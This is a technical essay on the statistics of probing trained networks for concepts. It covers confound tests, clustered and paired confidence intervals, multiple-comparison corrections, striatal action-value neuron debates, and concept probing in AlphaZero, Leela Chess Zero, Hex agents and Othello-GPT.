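A small p-value on the partial test doesn't prove that the probe reads the action. Suppose the network has a belief about the card and bases its bets on it. When a misleading raise from the opponent makes both the belief and the bet wrong, a probe that reads only the belief would make predictions that follow the bet, even among hands with the same card.

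In Spisak's simulations with 1,000 cases, the partial test detected a confound that explained about 4% of the variance in the predictions at least 94% of the time. With 100 cases, the confound had to explain about 12% for the test to detect it 75% to 98% of the time. The false alarm rate stayed near the intended 5% unless the data were extremely skewed. Partial rank correlation, a common shortcut, gave too many false alarms even when the data were only slightly non-normal or nonlinear.

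The test can also detect when a correction hasn't fully worked. Spisak trained models to predict autism diagnoses from the brain scans of 866 people at many imaging centres. A standard method for removing differences between centres reduced the influence of those differences, but the partial test still found a bias (p = 0.009). The test is therefore worth running even after regressing out the action and value. Adjusting for every available variable can do harm, so *Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think* (Sinha and Raamana, 2025) uses restricted permutations to measure the bias that a set of adjustments introduces.

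Spisak's simulated cases were independent of each other, but positions from the same game are not. A p-value doesn't give the size of a gain, so the researcher needs a confidence interval as well.

### An interval for a four-point gain

Suppose some opponents in the card game have a tell, such as a pause before raising. The agent observes the pause, but its bets and value estimates don't depend on it, so a probe could now be more accurate than a baseline that uses only the action and the value. On 2,000 test hands, the baseline is right 80% of the time, and a probe that also uses the activations is right 84% of the time.

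| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 1,480 | 200 |
| Probe wrong | 120 | 200 |

The probe is wrong on half of the hands that the baseline misses, but on only 7.5% of those that the baseline gets right. Its errors largely follow the baseline's, so the gain has to come from the 320 hands where only one of them is right. Let d be 1 if only the probe is right, −1 if only the baseline is right, and 0 otherwise. Then:

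mean of d = (200 − 120) / 2,000 = 0.04

variance of d = 320 / 2,000 − 0.04² = 0.158

If the hands were independent, the standard error would be √(0.158 / 2,000), or 0.9 points, and the 95% confidence interval would be about 2.3 to 5.7 points. Intervals computed this way would contain the true gain in 95% of repeated tests.

But the hands come from 200 games of ten hands each, with one opponent per game. If the opponent has a tell, the probe has an advantage throughout the game, and if not, it may have none at all. Suppose the correlation between the d of two hands in the same game is 0.5. The variance of the mean then grows by a factor of

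1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5

where m is the number of hands per game and ρ is the correlation. The 2,000 hands are worth only about 364 independent ones, and the interval widens to about −0.1 to 8.1 points. The true gain could be zero.

Playing 20 hands per game instead of 10 would only narrow the interval from ±4.1 points to ±4.0, while doubling the number of games would narrow it to ±2.9. If the researcher can take a single position from each of 2,000 games, the narrower interval of 2.3 to 5.7 is correct. This is easy with a network like AlphaZero, which needs only the last eight boards as input.

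The researcher can compute the interval without estimating ρ. They draw 200 games at random, with replacement, from the 200 test games, keep all ten hands of each, and compute the gain. They repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the gains as the interval. Drawing individual hands instead would make the interval too narrow again. The split into training and test data also has to keep whole games together, or the probe could learn a particular opponent's tell.

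Calculating a separate interval for each predictor and checking whether the two overlap can hide a real difference, because both predictors are tested on the same hands and their scores tend to rise and fall together. Suppose the probe scores 82% and the baseline 80%, with the probe alone right on 80 hands and the baseline alone right on 40. If we again treat the hands as independent, the separate intervals are 80.3% to 83.7% and 78.2% to 81.8%, which overlap. The interval for the paired difference is 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points, which is entirely above zero.

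### Variation between training runs

Resampling the test games shows how much the result depends on those games, but not how much it depends on the network. Training the same agent again from a different random seed, which sets its initial weights and the random events in training, can produce different activations. This doesn't matter if the claim is about one particular network, but if it is about what a training method produces, the number of networks matters more than the number of test games.

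Suppose five networks trained in the same way show gains of 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7 points. The average gain is 4, with a 95% interval across networks of 1.2 to 6.8. More test games can't remove the differences between networks, so only training more networks can narrow the interval much. Retraining the probe with several seeds takes less compute and shows whether the probe's own training adds variation.

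In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained a language model to decide whether to speak or stay silent in a group conversation. Its F1 score, averaged over the two choices, was 0.536 before reinforcement learning and either 0.520 or 0.549 afterwards, depending on the reward. Repeating one training method with different seeds produced differences as large as these, so they treat the three scores as indistinguishable.

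### Support, negative or undecided

An interval above zero suggests that the gain is real, but a real gain can be too small to matter. With enough games, even the small false gain from a noisy value estimate will be distinguishable from zero. The decision rule therefore needs a minimum margin, which the researcher sets before looking at the test results. With a margin of 2 points, the rule gives three verdicts:

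| Interval for the gain | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely above 2 points | Support | 2.3 to 5.7 |
| Entirely below 2 points | Negative | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Includes 2 points | Undecided | −0.1 to 8.1 |

The same 2,000 hands support the claim if the researcher ignores which game each hand came from, but the result is undecided if they resample by game. In the negative example, the interval excludes zero, so there is probably a gain, but it is smaller than the margin. An undecided result means that more data is needed, and it is a mistake to report it as negative.

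The margin should exceed any gain the method can produce by itself. The researcher can estimate this false gain by running the whole analysis on fake labels drawn from the baseline's predictions. The margin also has to be well below the headroom. If the best possible predictor of the card reached only 81.5%, no network could achieve a 2-point gain, and the researcher would learn nothing about the network from a negative verdict.

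The margin also determines how many games the test needs. If the measured gain stayed at 4 points, it would take about 840 games of ten hands for the whole interval to be above the 2-point margin. But the measured gain varies from sample to sample, so with that many games, a true gain of 4 points would still not be supported about half the time. For an 80% chance of support, the researcher needs about 1,700 games.

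### Choosing among layers and testing many concepts

A researcher who probes all twenty of AlphaZero's blocks and reports only the best can find a gain where none exists. Suppose that no block adds anything to the action and value, and that each estimated gain has a standard error of 2.1 points, as in the card game when resampled by game. If the errors were independent, the largest of the twenty gains would average about 3.9 points, almost the same as the four-point gain in the card game.

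There would also be a 40% chance that at least one of the twenty intervals was entirely above zero, compared with 2.5% for a single layer. The real risk is lower because neighbouring layers have similar activations, but it is still well above 2.5%. The margin helps when the true gains are zero, but much less when they are just below the margin.

Nested selection avoids the problem by using different games to choose the layer and to run the final test. The researcher trains the probes on one set of games, picks the layer on a second, and measures the gain on a third. The researcher also needs to settle the type of probe, the penalty on its weights and the width of the value bands before using the third set.

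When there are too few games for three sets, nested cross-validation can use them more efficiently. Spisak's brain-scan study used each of ten outer folds once as test data and chose the penalty using ten inner folds within the remaining data. It also removed the confounds inside the outer folds. The selected layer may differ between outer folds, in which case the final score measures the selection procedure rather than any single layer.

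Testing many concepts causes a similar problem, which nested selection alone doesn't solve if the researcher wants to report every concept that passes. Jaderberg and colleagues probed their capture-the-flag agent for 200 features. If none of 200 features added anything to the action and value, about five would still produce intervals entirely above zero.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 200 features, each 95% interval becomes a 99.975% interval, which is nearly twice as wide. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no more than 5% times its rank divided by the number of tests, and counts every result up to that point as a finding. When the tests are independent, the expected share of findings that are false is at most 5%.

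Gains for related layers or concepts are often correlated, and resampling can account for this. For each resample of the games, the researcher measures how far each layer's gain is from its original estimate and keeps the largest difference. The distribution of these maxima shows how wide the intervals must be to cover all the layers at once. A claim that no layer adds more than the margin needs no such correction, because it already requires every interval to fall below the margin.

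### Action-value neurons in the striatum

Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute. Many hold that neurons in the striatum, a deep brain region that helps animals learn from reward, represent action values. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) argue in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* that the evidence doesn't establish this.

In the usual experiment, an animal repeatedly chooses between two actions, each with its own probability of reward, and the probabilities change from one block of trials to the next. The researchers estimate the value Q of each action from the animal's choices and rewards. After each trial, they update the value of the chosen action:

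new Q = Q + α(R − Q)

R is the reward and α is the learning rate. They then regress each neuron's spike count on the two values and classify it as an action-value neuron if exactly one of the values has a significant coefficient. Several prominent studies had classified between 10% and 40% of striatal neurons as action-value neurons this way.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates drifted at random and were unrelated to the task. The method classified 42% of them as action-value neurons, although chance should have produced just under 10%. It also identified 42% of simulated neurons that did follow an action value. When they paired recordings from unrelated experiments with simulated action values, the method also classified 36% of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats as action-value neurons.

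The significance test assumes that the trials are independent. But action values change gradually as the animal learns, and firing rates drift for other reasons, so the two are often correlated by chance. This is the same problem as the correlated hands in the card game, except that here the correlation can last a whole session. Doubling the number of blocks didn't reduce the false findings. More trials lower the threshold for significance, but the test still treats each trial as independent evidence.

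The method fails even without drift. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner that adjusts its probability of choosing each action directly and never computes an action value. The method classified 38% of the neurons that followed this probability as action-value neurons. The probability correlates with both estimated action values, in opposite directions, but spike counts are noisy, so often only one correlation is significant. The method then treats the other correlation as absent when the result is only undecided. Adding the chosen action to the regression reduced the figure only to 36%, so this control left most of the policy confound in place.

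To deal with drift, they compared how well each neuron's activity fit the action values from its own session with how well it fit those from other sessions. A neuron that only drifts should fit both about equally well. This test classified random neurons as action-value neurons no more often than chance, but it found only 29% of the true action-value neurons. They then applied it to 214 neurons that other researchers had recorded in rats, in the nucleus accumbens, which is part of the striatum, and the nearby ventral pallidum. The standard method classified 32% of these as action-value neurons, while the new test classified 3.6%, and about 2% would pass the new test by chance.

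They also propose a different experiment, in which coloured cues mark four pairs of reward probabilities presented in random order. The analysis regresses spike counts from the later trials on the sum and difference of these probabilities, rather than on values estimated from behaviour. The sum and difference are uncorrelated if the two probabilities have equal variance. A policy neuron's activity should depend only on the difference, while an action-value neuron's should depend on both. In simulations, 32% of action-value neurons passed this test, compared with 5% of policy neurons and 0.2% of drifting neurons.

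One objection in the published anonymous reviews of Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's paper was that a test that misses about 70% of true action-value neurons could easily miss a real representation. Another was that the recordings came from areas where the original researchers had found few action-value signals. Both are good reasons not to treat the 3.6% as evidence that action-value representations are absent, and Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein don't claim that it is.

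In the main reply, *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) reanalysed their own earlier recordings from 27 rats. They first checked four tests on simulated neurons with no action-value signal, and all four gave about the expected 5% false positives. One test was the comparison with other sessions, another used simulated sessions, and the remaining two randomised each neuron's activity while preserving its slow fluctuations.

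On the real recordings, three of the tests found action-value signals in every area except the dorsolateral striatum. The comparison with other sessions found fewer signals, but still more than chance in several areas, including parts of the striatum. Shin and colleagues argue that this comparison may be too strict for their experiment, because the better side switched about every 40 trials, so action values in different sessions rose and fell at similar times. Chess might pose the same problem, because most games begin level and become more one-sided.

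Their reply is convincing about drift, at least for these recordings, but less so about policy. Most of their action-value neurons also responded to the sum or the difference of the two values, and no more than 23% in any area responded to an action value alone. A reviewer of Shin and colleagues' paper pointed out that the sum and difference are combinations of the two action values. A linear analysis therefore can't determine which of these quantities a neuron represents.

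Researchers continue to report such neurons. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* reports that the activity of some of the 5,109 striatal units recorded in eight mice varied with action values estimated from behaviour.

A reviewer of the 2018 paper suggested a more direct way to separate value from policy. Suppose an animal chooses according to the ratio of two rewards, and picks A 80% of the time when A is worth four times as much as B. The experimenter offers 8 for A and 2 for B on some trials, and 4 and 1 on others. The probability of choosing A is the same on all these trials, but A's value is twice as high when the rewards are 8 and 2, so only a neuron that tracks value should change its firing.

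The same test works in the card game if the agent has trained with different stakes. Doubling both the win and the loss doubles the value of a bet but doesn't change whether betting is a good idea. If the output of a probe for the opponent's card changes when only the stakes change, the probe is picking up the value.

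## Chess and Hex: human concepts in AlphaZero-style networks

Chess has no stakes to double, so a researcher can't change a position's value while holding everything else fixed. The board determines both the value and the facts that researchers probe for. Players also named many of those facts, such as king safety, because they help show who is winning. Human chess concepts are therefore hard to separate from an agent's evaluation. The 2021 study of AlphaZero by McGrath and colleagues set the pattern for later work on these concepts.

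### Labelling and probing the concepts

In that study, a concept is any function that takes a position and returns a number. Some concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess engine that evaluates a position by combining hand-written terms such as material, king safety, mobility and threats. Many terms have a score for each side, and the researchers mainly used the difference between the two sides' scores. They also wrote 116 concepts of their own, such as whether the position contains a fork or a pin.

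For graded concepts, they chose the probe's weights to minimise

mean squared error + λ · (Σ|wᵢ| + |b|)

The part in brackets penalises the absolute size of every weight, which pushes most weights to zero and makes the probe "sparse", so it relies on only a small share of the 16,384 activations. The researchers fitted a separate probe for each concept at every block of the network and at many checkpoints, copies of the network saved during its million training steps. This gave a grid of scores for each concept, showing where in the network and when in training a linear probe could predict the concept.

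The probe for Stockfish's total score had a very low R² early in training, but once the network had trained for 64,000 steps, the probe's R² after ten blocks was above 0.75. Probes also did well at detecting whether the opponent was threatening immediate checkmate. Probes for several pawn concepts did poorly throughout, perhaps because a sparse probe can't use enough squares to track many pawns. A second training run produced similar grids, so the results don't depend on one random seed. But a confound with the value would probably appear in both runs, since both networks learn to evaluate positions.

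The sparsity penalty also weakens the input baseline. A probe could easily read each side's piece count from the board, but the difference between the two counts became predictable only after training. A linear probe without the penalty could compute that difference exactly from the board by subtracting one count from the other. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the penalty restricts the probe to a limited part of its input, and that later blocks encode the difference compactly. Beating the input baseline on material therefore shows that the network has made a simple fact easier to read.

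### Concepts that are evaluations and concepts that correlate with them

The concepts differ in how closely they relate to the network's value and policy, so a high score has a different rival explanation for each kind:

| Target | Relation to value or policy | Rival explanation for a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score | It is an evaluation | The probe reads AlphaZero's own value |
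| Material, king safety, mobility, threats | They help to predict the value | The probe reads the value, perhaps combined with other features |
| A threat of immediate checkmate | It limits which moves are sensible | The probe reads a preference for defensive moves |
| Having both bishops | Probably weak | The probe reads the board, which the network copies forward |

The R² of 0.75 for Stockfish's total score shows strong agreement between two chess programs, but it provides little evidence about whether AlphaZero represents anything besides its own evaluation.

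The probe's largest errors are also consistent with it partly reading AlphaZero's value. McGrath and colleagues looked at the 0.05% of test positions where the probe's prediction was furthest from Stockfish's score. In 12 of them its prediction was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can leave out such a capture because its search will play out the exchange, whereas AlphaZero's network has to account for it. However, a separate feature for queens under attack would produce the same errors. Spisak's partial confounder test could check whether the probe's predictions follow AlphaZero's value more closely than Stockfish's score explains.

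The timing of changes during AlphaZero's training is suggestive, but it can't show whether value or action confounds explain the probe scores for king safety, mobility and threats. Probe scores for many concepts began to rise at around 32,000 training steps. From about then on, king safety, mobility and threats helped to predict AlphaZero's value. Its choice of opening moves changed rapidly between 25,000 and 60,000 steps. So the concepts became easier to decode just as both the value and the policy were improving.

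The probe scores for threats and imbalance, a term that compares the two sides' mix of pieces, are harder to explain by a value confound. In well-trained networks, both scores peaked in an early block and then fell sharply, whereas a probe that relied on the value should usually do better near the output, where the value is easiest to read. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses these concepts in intermediate calculations and then discards them or encodes them in a more complex way. Imbalance also contributed almost nothing to a linear prediction of the value, which makes a value confound even less likely for that concept.

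The paper acknowledges that when researchers train a probe, "we cannot tell if we are getting a confounder or the concept ...". Testing on new positions doesn't help, because a confounder that predicts the concept in the training positions usually predicts it in the new ones too. The study's two controls, the board and the random targets, don't include AlphaZero's move or value.

The usual remedy is to intervene, but changing one chess concept tends to change others. In the paper's example, a queen can't move without exposing its own king to check, and removing the possibility of capturing the queen would put the king in check. Editing the activations instead may push the network into a state that never occurs in play, and its later calculations may stop making sense.

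Before seeing the other quantitative results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, studied 100 games between the network at 32,000 training steps and the network at 64,000. He thought the main difference was that the later network handled king safety better in imbalanced positions. This makes it more plausible that king safety affects AlphaZero's play, but a better evaluation could produce the same games without any separate estimate of king safety.

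### Shuffled boards in Hex

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, studied similar questions in Hex, where two players take turns filling cells and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. They used publicly available AlphaZero-style agents on a 9×9 board, and their main agent had eight layers. They probed for nine concepts, all patterns that Hex players learn. In a bridge, for example, two pieces of one colour share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one of those cells, the player can fill the other, so the pieces are effectively connected.

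For each concept, the researchers generated about 2,500 boards. They placed the concept's pattern on an empty board and added random enemy pieces. For boards without the concept, they kept the same number of pieces but scattered the ones that formed the pattern. They also made a "short-term" version, in which the pattern is joined to the edges of the board so that using it wins the game, and a "long-term" version, in which using it isn't enough to win.

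Their control was to move every cell of each board to a new place, using the same rearrangement for all boards. They ran the network on these shuffled boards and trained a second set of probes to predict the original labels. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on real boards − accuracy on shuffled boards

A shuffled board contains the same information as the original, so a linear probe on the raw cells would score equally well on both. If a probe on the network's activations scores higher on real boards, the network must be responding to the arrangement of the pieces. Selectivity was high for the short-term concepts and slightly lower for the long-term ones. It was low for two concepts about "ladders", rows of forced moves along an edge, because probes could easily detect these even on shuffled boards.

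Shuffling does not control for the value or the best move, because it also destroys their relation to the concept. On a real short-term board, the bridge completes a winning chain, so the value should be high. Shuffling breaks up the chain, so the value no longer indicates whether the original board had a bridge. The probe on real boards can use the value but the probe on shuffled boards can't, so selectivity includes the value's full contribution.

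Suppose a network stores only whether the player has a forced win, and the player has one on 95% of boards with a bridge and 15% of boards without. If the two kinds of board are equally common, a probe for the bridge will be right on 90% of real boards and about half of shuffled ones. Its selectivity is then about 40 points, even though the network does not represent bridges.

The same argument applies to the best move, since one can infer that a bridge is present from a policy that puts high probability on one of its two cells. A better control would compare boards with a bridge to boards where the player wins just as surely through another pattern and the winning move is the same. Lovering and colleagues did not use the agent's policy or value outputs in their probes.

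This problem affects the long-term concepts less because they don't decide the game. Probes detect long-term concepts best in the middle layers and short-term concepts best in the last layers. Lovering and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that short-term concepts feed directly into the choice of move. If so, the high short-term scores may largely reflect the policy, and the long-term scores are better evidence for the concepts themselves. However, even a long-term bridge helps its owner, so its presence may raise the value a little.

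One of their results avoids the confound. The agent's architecture doesn't specify which cells are neighbours, so the agent has to learn this. Lovering and colleagues compared each cell's first-layer weights with those of every other cell. By the 15th of 20 checkpoints, the cells with the most similar weights were nearly the same as the true neighbours. These weights are the same in every position, so they can't be a proxy for the move or value in any particular one. But this result shows only that the agent learned the layout of the board, not that it recognises a bridge.

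### What the Hex agent's moves add

Lovering and colleagues also tested whether the agent could use each concept to win. For each one, they built 100 boards on which the agent would lose unless it used the pattern. In the bridge test, the opponent fills one of the two empty cells and threatens to complete a chain, so the agent must fill the other. By the end of training, the agent could use all seven helpful patterns to win.

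The other two concepts involve moves that a player should avoid. For instance, a dead cell can't affect the result, whoever fills it. At the end of training, the agent still made such moves in 25% of the tests. Its training rewards winning but not winning quickly, so a wasted move in a won game doesn't reduce its reward. Probes also scored lower on these concepts than on the others. This could be because much of the selectivity on the other concepts came from the value, which dead cells don't affect. But it could also be because learning about cells that don't matter does little to help an agent win.

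The behavioural tests can't separate a concept from the policy either, because an agent passes them by choosing the right move. A network that stored only a good policy would pass, and a probe could find the concept in that policy. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that passing doesn't establish that the agent has the concept, and that all the tests of helpful patterns could be read as "block the opponent's chain". They also didn't test whether failing to recognise a concept on a particular board leads to a mistake on that board.

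The order of learning is also consistent with a policy confound. The agent's behaviour began to improve before the probes did, and its tree search passed the tests earlier in training than its policy network alone. Lovering and colleagues infer that search discovers the concepts and that the network learns them as its policy is trained to imitate the search. But a probe that detected only the policy would improve during the same period.

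### Do safety concepts only mark certain kinds of move?

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) directly tested one form of action confound in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine trained in the same way as AlphaZero. They applied its policy module to intermediate layers to see which move the engine would choose at each layer. In some puzzles, the engine favored the winning move at an intermediate layer but not in its final output. The researchers suspected that the late layers had learned to favor safe play.

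They didn't train probes for safety. They calculated how much a layer's policy would change each Stockfish concept on average:

preference = Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)]

Here π(m) is the probability of move m and c is the concept's score. From this they derived a direction in the activations that raises or lowers the final policy's preference for a concept. The best result came from lowering the preference for reducing the opponent's threats. Making this edit at layer 13 raised the share of solved puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%, and in a separate set it recovered 71.7% of the puzzles whose solution the network had found and then dropped.

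This could instead be because "opponent threats" simply marks quiet moves. Steering against it would then make the model play more forcing moves, whatever their risk. In 98.3% of the dropped puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, while in 68.3% the model plays a quiet move instead.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore measured how strongly each of 31 concepts marks four types of move: captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. In each position they took the solution and the model's eight most probable moves. They used AUC to measure how well the change in a concept separates moves of one type from the rest. A concept's encoding strength is the largest distance of its AUC from 0.5 across the four types. Captures served as a positive control because they change the material count. Material separated them from other moves almost perfectly, so the measure can detect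 a concept that marks a move type.

Concepts that marked move types more strongly also tended to steer better, with a rank correlation of 0.45 for recovering dropped puzzles at layer 13. Move type explains part of the effect. Sandmann and colleagues tested whether it explains all of it by fitting a line through the 27 concepts unrelated to safety, predicting how well a concept steers from its encoding strength. Three of the four safety concepts steered better than the line predicted, by 1.7 to 3.2 times the typical deviation of the other concepts. The fourth, the player's own king safety, was only slightly above the line.

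The result makes it unlikely that opponent threats, the concept furthest above the line, works only by marking one of these four types. The evidence is weaker at the lower end of the range, because about one concept in 22 would be 1.7 standard deviations above the line by chance if the deviations are roughly normal. The test also doesn't rule out narrower types, such as sacrifices near the enemy king, or combinations of types, because it uses only each concept's strongest link to a single type.

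Sandmann and colleagues' work concerns steering rather than probing, and it doesn't address the value. They derive the steering direction from the policy, so successful steering shows that the direction changes which moves the model prefers. That can happen whether or not the network has a separate estimate of safety.

The comparison across concepts could still be useful for probes. A researcher could plot each concept's probe score against the score of its action-and-value baseline and look for concepts well above the general trend. Stockfish's total score would be a good positive control, because the value should predict it well. But the other concepts may be confounded too, so scoring above their trend is weaker evidence than a residual gain.

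### A residual test for king safety

King safety would be a good concept to test directly, since Leela's networks are public and Stockfish 8 can score king safety in any position. The probe's target would be the score for the side to move minus the opponent's score.

The baseline would contain Leela's move probabilities, its estimated chances of a win, draw and loss, Stockfish's other terms, and the board. Including the other terms prevents a false gain from subtracting material from the value, and including the board prevents one from copied piece positions. Conditional probing then compares a probe on this baseline with one that also gets one layer's activations. Both probes need to be simple, or they could calculate king safety from the board.

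A stricter baseline would also include the value of the position after each legal move. These values can contain much information that the current position's value lacks. In the dropped puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues studied, Leela's average estimated chance of winning was 21.6% before the solution move and 75.6% after it. If the gain disappears only with this baseline, the activations may contain only an early estimate of how good each move is.

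The researcher would train both probes on ordinary positions and test them on matched pairs from other games. The two positions in a pair have the same pieces, the same most probable move with a similar probability, and nearly the same value. Their king-safety scores differ by at least one standard deviation, and each probe has to pick the position with the higher score. A predictor given only the move and the value should be right about half the time, and if it does much better, the matching is too loose.

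Training a probe on the matched pairs would be a mistake because matching creates correlations that don't exist in ordinary play. If two positions have equal values and equal material, the one with the safer king is probably worse in some other respect, such as mobility. A probe trained on the pairs could learn to score well by picking the position with less mobility, without any information about the king.

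Suppose there are 4,000 pairs, each drawn from two games that no other pair uses, and the researcher has set a margin of 3 percentage points. If exactly one of the two probes is right on 20% of the pairs, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.4 points either side of the measured gain. A gain of 6 points gives an interval of 4.6 to 7.4, which supports the claim that Leela represents king safety beyond the move and the value. A gain of 1 point gives −0.4 to 2.4, which counts against that claim. If the interval were below the margin at every layer, the high probe scores for king safety would be no reason to think that Leela does more than choose good moves and evaluate positions well.

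## Othello: the board decoded from a model that predicts moves

AlphaZero and Leela receive the board as input, so a probe on their activations may find information that the network merely copied forward. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) studied Othello-GPT, a small language model that never receives the board state. Its "words" are the squares of the board, and it predicts the next move from a list of earlier moves, such as C5, C4, C3.

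In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. Each new disc has to trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. All the trapped discs then change colour. A move can flip discs several squares away, so the list of moves doesn't directly show each disc's current colour.

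Li and colleagues trained the model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. They also trained a model without the games that open with C5, and its error rate was 0.02%, so memorising games can't explain the result.

Othello-GPT has no value output and gets no reward for winning, so a probe has no value estimate to pick up. Its policy is the probability it gives each possible next move. Moves in the training games were chosen at random from the legal ones, so the best possible prediction gives each legal move the same probability and every other move zero. A well-trained model's policy is therefore close to a list of the legal moves. That list depends on the board, so a probe trained to decode the board could be decoding the list instead.

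### Labelling discs by owner instead of colour

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% at the network's best layer, compared with about 25% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

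Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that linear probes had been inaccurate because of how the squares were labelled. They labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the current player's point of view. A linear probe for these labels reached 99.6% accuracy on the same network, compared with about 75% for black, white and empty.

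To see why, suppose an activation is +1 when a square holds the current player's disc and −1 when it holds the opponent's. +1 then means a black disc on Black's turns and a white disc on White's turns, so over a whole game the activation has almost no correlation with colour. Colour is the XOR of owner and turn, which a linear probe can't compute but a probe with a hidden layer can, as in the treasure game.

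An accuracy of 75% is also less impressive than it sounds. A square outside the centre is empty if nobody has played there, which is easy to read from the list of moves. If 46% of squares are empty, a predictor that identifies them all and guesses each disc's colour at random will score about 73%.

### What flipping adds to placement

A short opening shows that a model must compute more than who placed each disc. Rows are lettered and columns are numbered. Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and White with discs on D5 and E4.

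| Move | Discs that change colour |
|---|---|
| Black plays C5 | D5 turns black |
| White plays C4 | D4 turns white |
| Black plays C3 | C4 and D4 turn black |

Black now owns every disc except E4. Somebody who remembered only who placed each disc would get two of the seven wrong, thinking that C4 and D5 were white. They would be right about D4 only because it changed colour twice.

Garg tested how much this kind of memory can explain. He ran the original Othello-GPT on 1,000 random games and took eight positions from each, which gave 512,000 squares to classify. He split the data by game. He then built three baselines from the list of moves, each including the information in the one before it. None of them simulates a flip. The shares of headroom in the table are for linear probes.

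| Information in the baseline | Accuracy, black/white/empty | Headroom recovered | Accuracy, mine/theirs/empty | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and the square's position | 0.62 | 33% | 0.62 | 96% |
| Whether either player used the square in the last four moves, and its distance from the last move | 0.66 | 24% | 0.66 | 96% |
| Who placed a disc on the square, and how long ago | 0.80 | −30% | 0.81 | 92% |

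The linear probe for black, white and empty scored 0.74. It beat the two weaker baselines but fell below the third, so memory of who placed each disc is enough to explain its score. The linear probe for mine, theirs and empty scored 0.99, while the best baseline for those labels scored 0.81. The moves determine the board, so the maximum possible score is 1, and the probe closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and the maximum.

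The difference is larger on the squares that hold a disc, where the best baseline for the relative labels is right only 65% of the time. The relative probe is right on about 97% of those squares even if all of its errors are on them.

Garg also ran conditional probing with linear probes. Adding the activations to the placement record lowered accuracy by 0.001 for the labels black, white and empty. For mine, theirs and empty, it raised accuracy from 0.81 (95% interval 0.803 to 0.814) to 0.99 (0.984 to 0.992). Garg obtained the intervals by resampling whole games. A paired interval for the gain would be better, but a gain of about 18 points would exceed any reasonable margin.

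Garg's nonlinear probe for black, white and empty reached 89% accuracy, or 45% of the headroom. That probably understates what the network represents, since he trained his probes on only about 4,700 positions per square. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe reached 98.3%, which would be roughly 90% of the headroom if the two sets of positions are comparable.

The placement baseline is also weaker than it could be, because it describes each square mainly by its own history and so can't detect, for example, that C3 and C5 have trapped C4. Garg acknowledges that a baseline with approximate rules for flipping would score higher, which would reduce the share of the headroom that the probe recovers. But a baseline that recorded every move in order would contain the model's whole input, and a powerful enough predictor could calculate the board from it.

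In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) separate who placed each disc from the state of the board by changing the rules. In one variant, a move flips only the outermost two discs in a trapped line, so the same sequence of moves can lead to a different board than in ordinary Othello. The record of who placed each disc doesn't depend on the flipping rule, but linear probes could still read each game's board from a model trained on that game.

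### Controlling for the moves the model predicts

Garg's baselines contain past moves, which are the model's input. Random players chose those moves, so controlling for them doesn't control for the model's own policy. The variants in *MetaOthello* don't control for it either, because different boards often allow different next moves.

After C5, C4, C3, the three legal moves, together with the occupied squares and the last move, determine the colour of every disc. White can play B4, C6 or E6. From B4, White can trap discs only down column 4, so C4 must be black. From C6, White could trap discs along row C or on the diagonal through D5. Row C is impossible because C4 is black and Black has just played C3, so D5 must be black. The placement record gives the wrong colour for both C4 and D5.

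Later in the game, the legal moves give less information about the board. Whether a move to an empty square is legal depends only on the discs in line with that square. When only one square is empty, at most 27 of the 63 discs are in line with it, so at least 36 have no effect on whether a move there is legal.

A test of the policy confound would add the predicted moves to the baseline:

1. For each square, record Garg's placement features, the map of occupied squares and the probabilities that the model gives to all 60 moves.
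2. Train a nonlinear predictor on this baseline, because a linear one can't carry out deductions like those above.
3. Hold its predictions fixed and train a linear probe on the activations to correct them.
4. Measure the gain on new games, separately for early and late positions.

It would be worth running the test first controlling only for a yes-or-no list of the moves the model treats as legal, and then controlling for the exact probabilities. The probabilities are a much stronger control because they may identify the position.

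The test would be clearest on discs that could change colour without changing the legal moves. A program can find them by flipping each disc in turn and recalculating the moves. If the probe still beat the baseline on these discs, the legal moves would poorly explain its score. This seems likely, because a probe could hardly reach 99% over whole games while missing many of them. Tracking such discs may also help Othello-GPT predict later moves, whereas an agent trained only to win might not need to track them.

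No published study appears to have run this test. In the closest work, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) retrain a model instead of probing it. They give each board a random label of 0 or 1, train the model further on a small set of labelled examples, and look at its predictions for other games. If the model sorts games by their boards, it should give similar predictions for two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and often different predictions for different boards. In Othello, the retrained models tended to group boards with the same legal next moves.

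This makes the legal moves a serious rival explanation, but it doesn't show that the board is missing from the activations. A model may represent both the board and the legal moves, and a little further training may favour whichever is easier to use.

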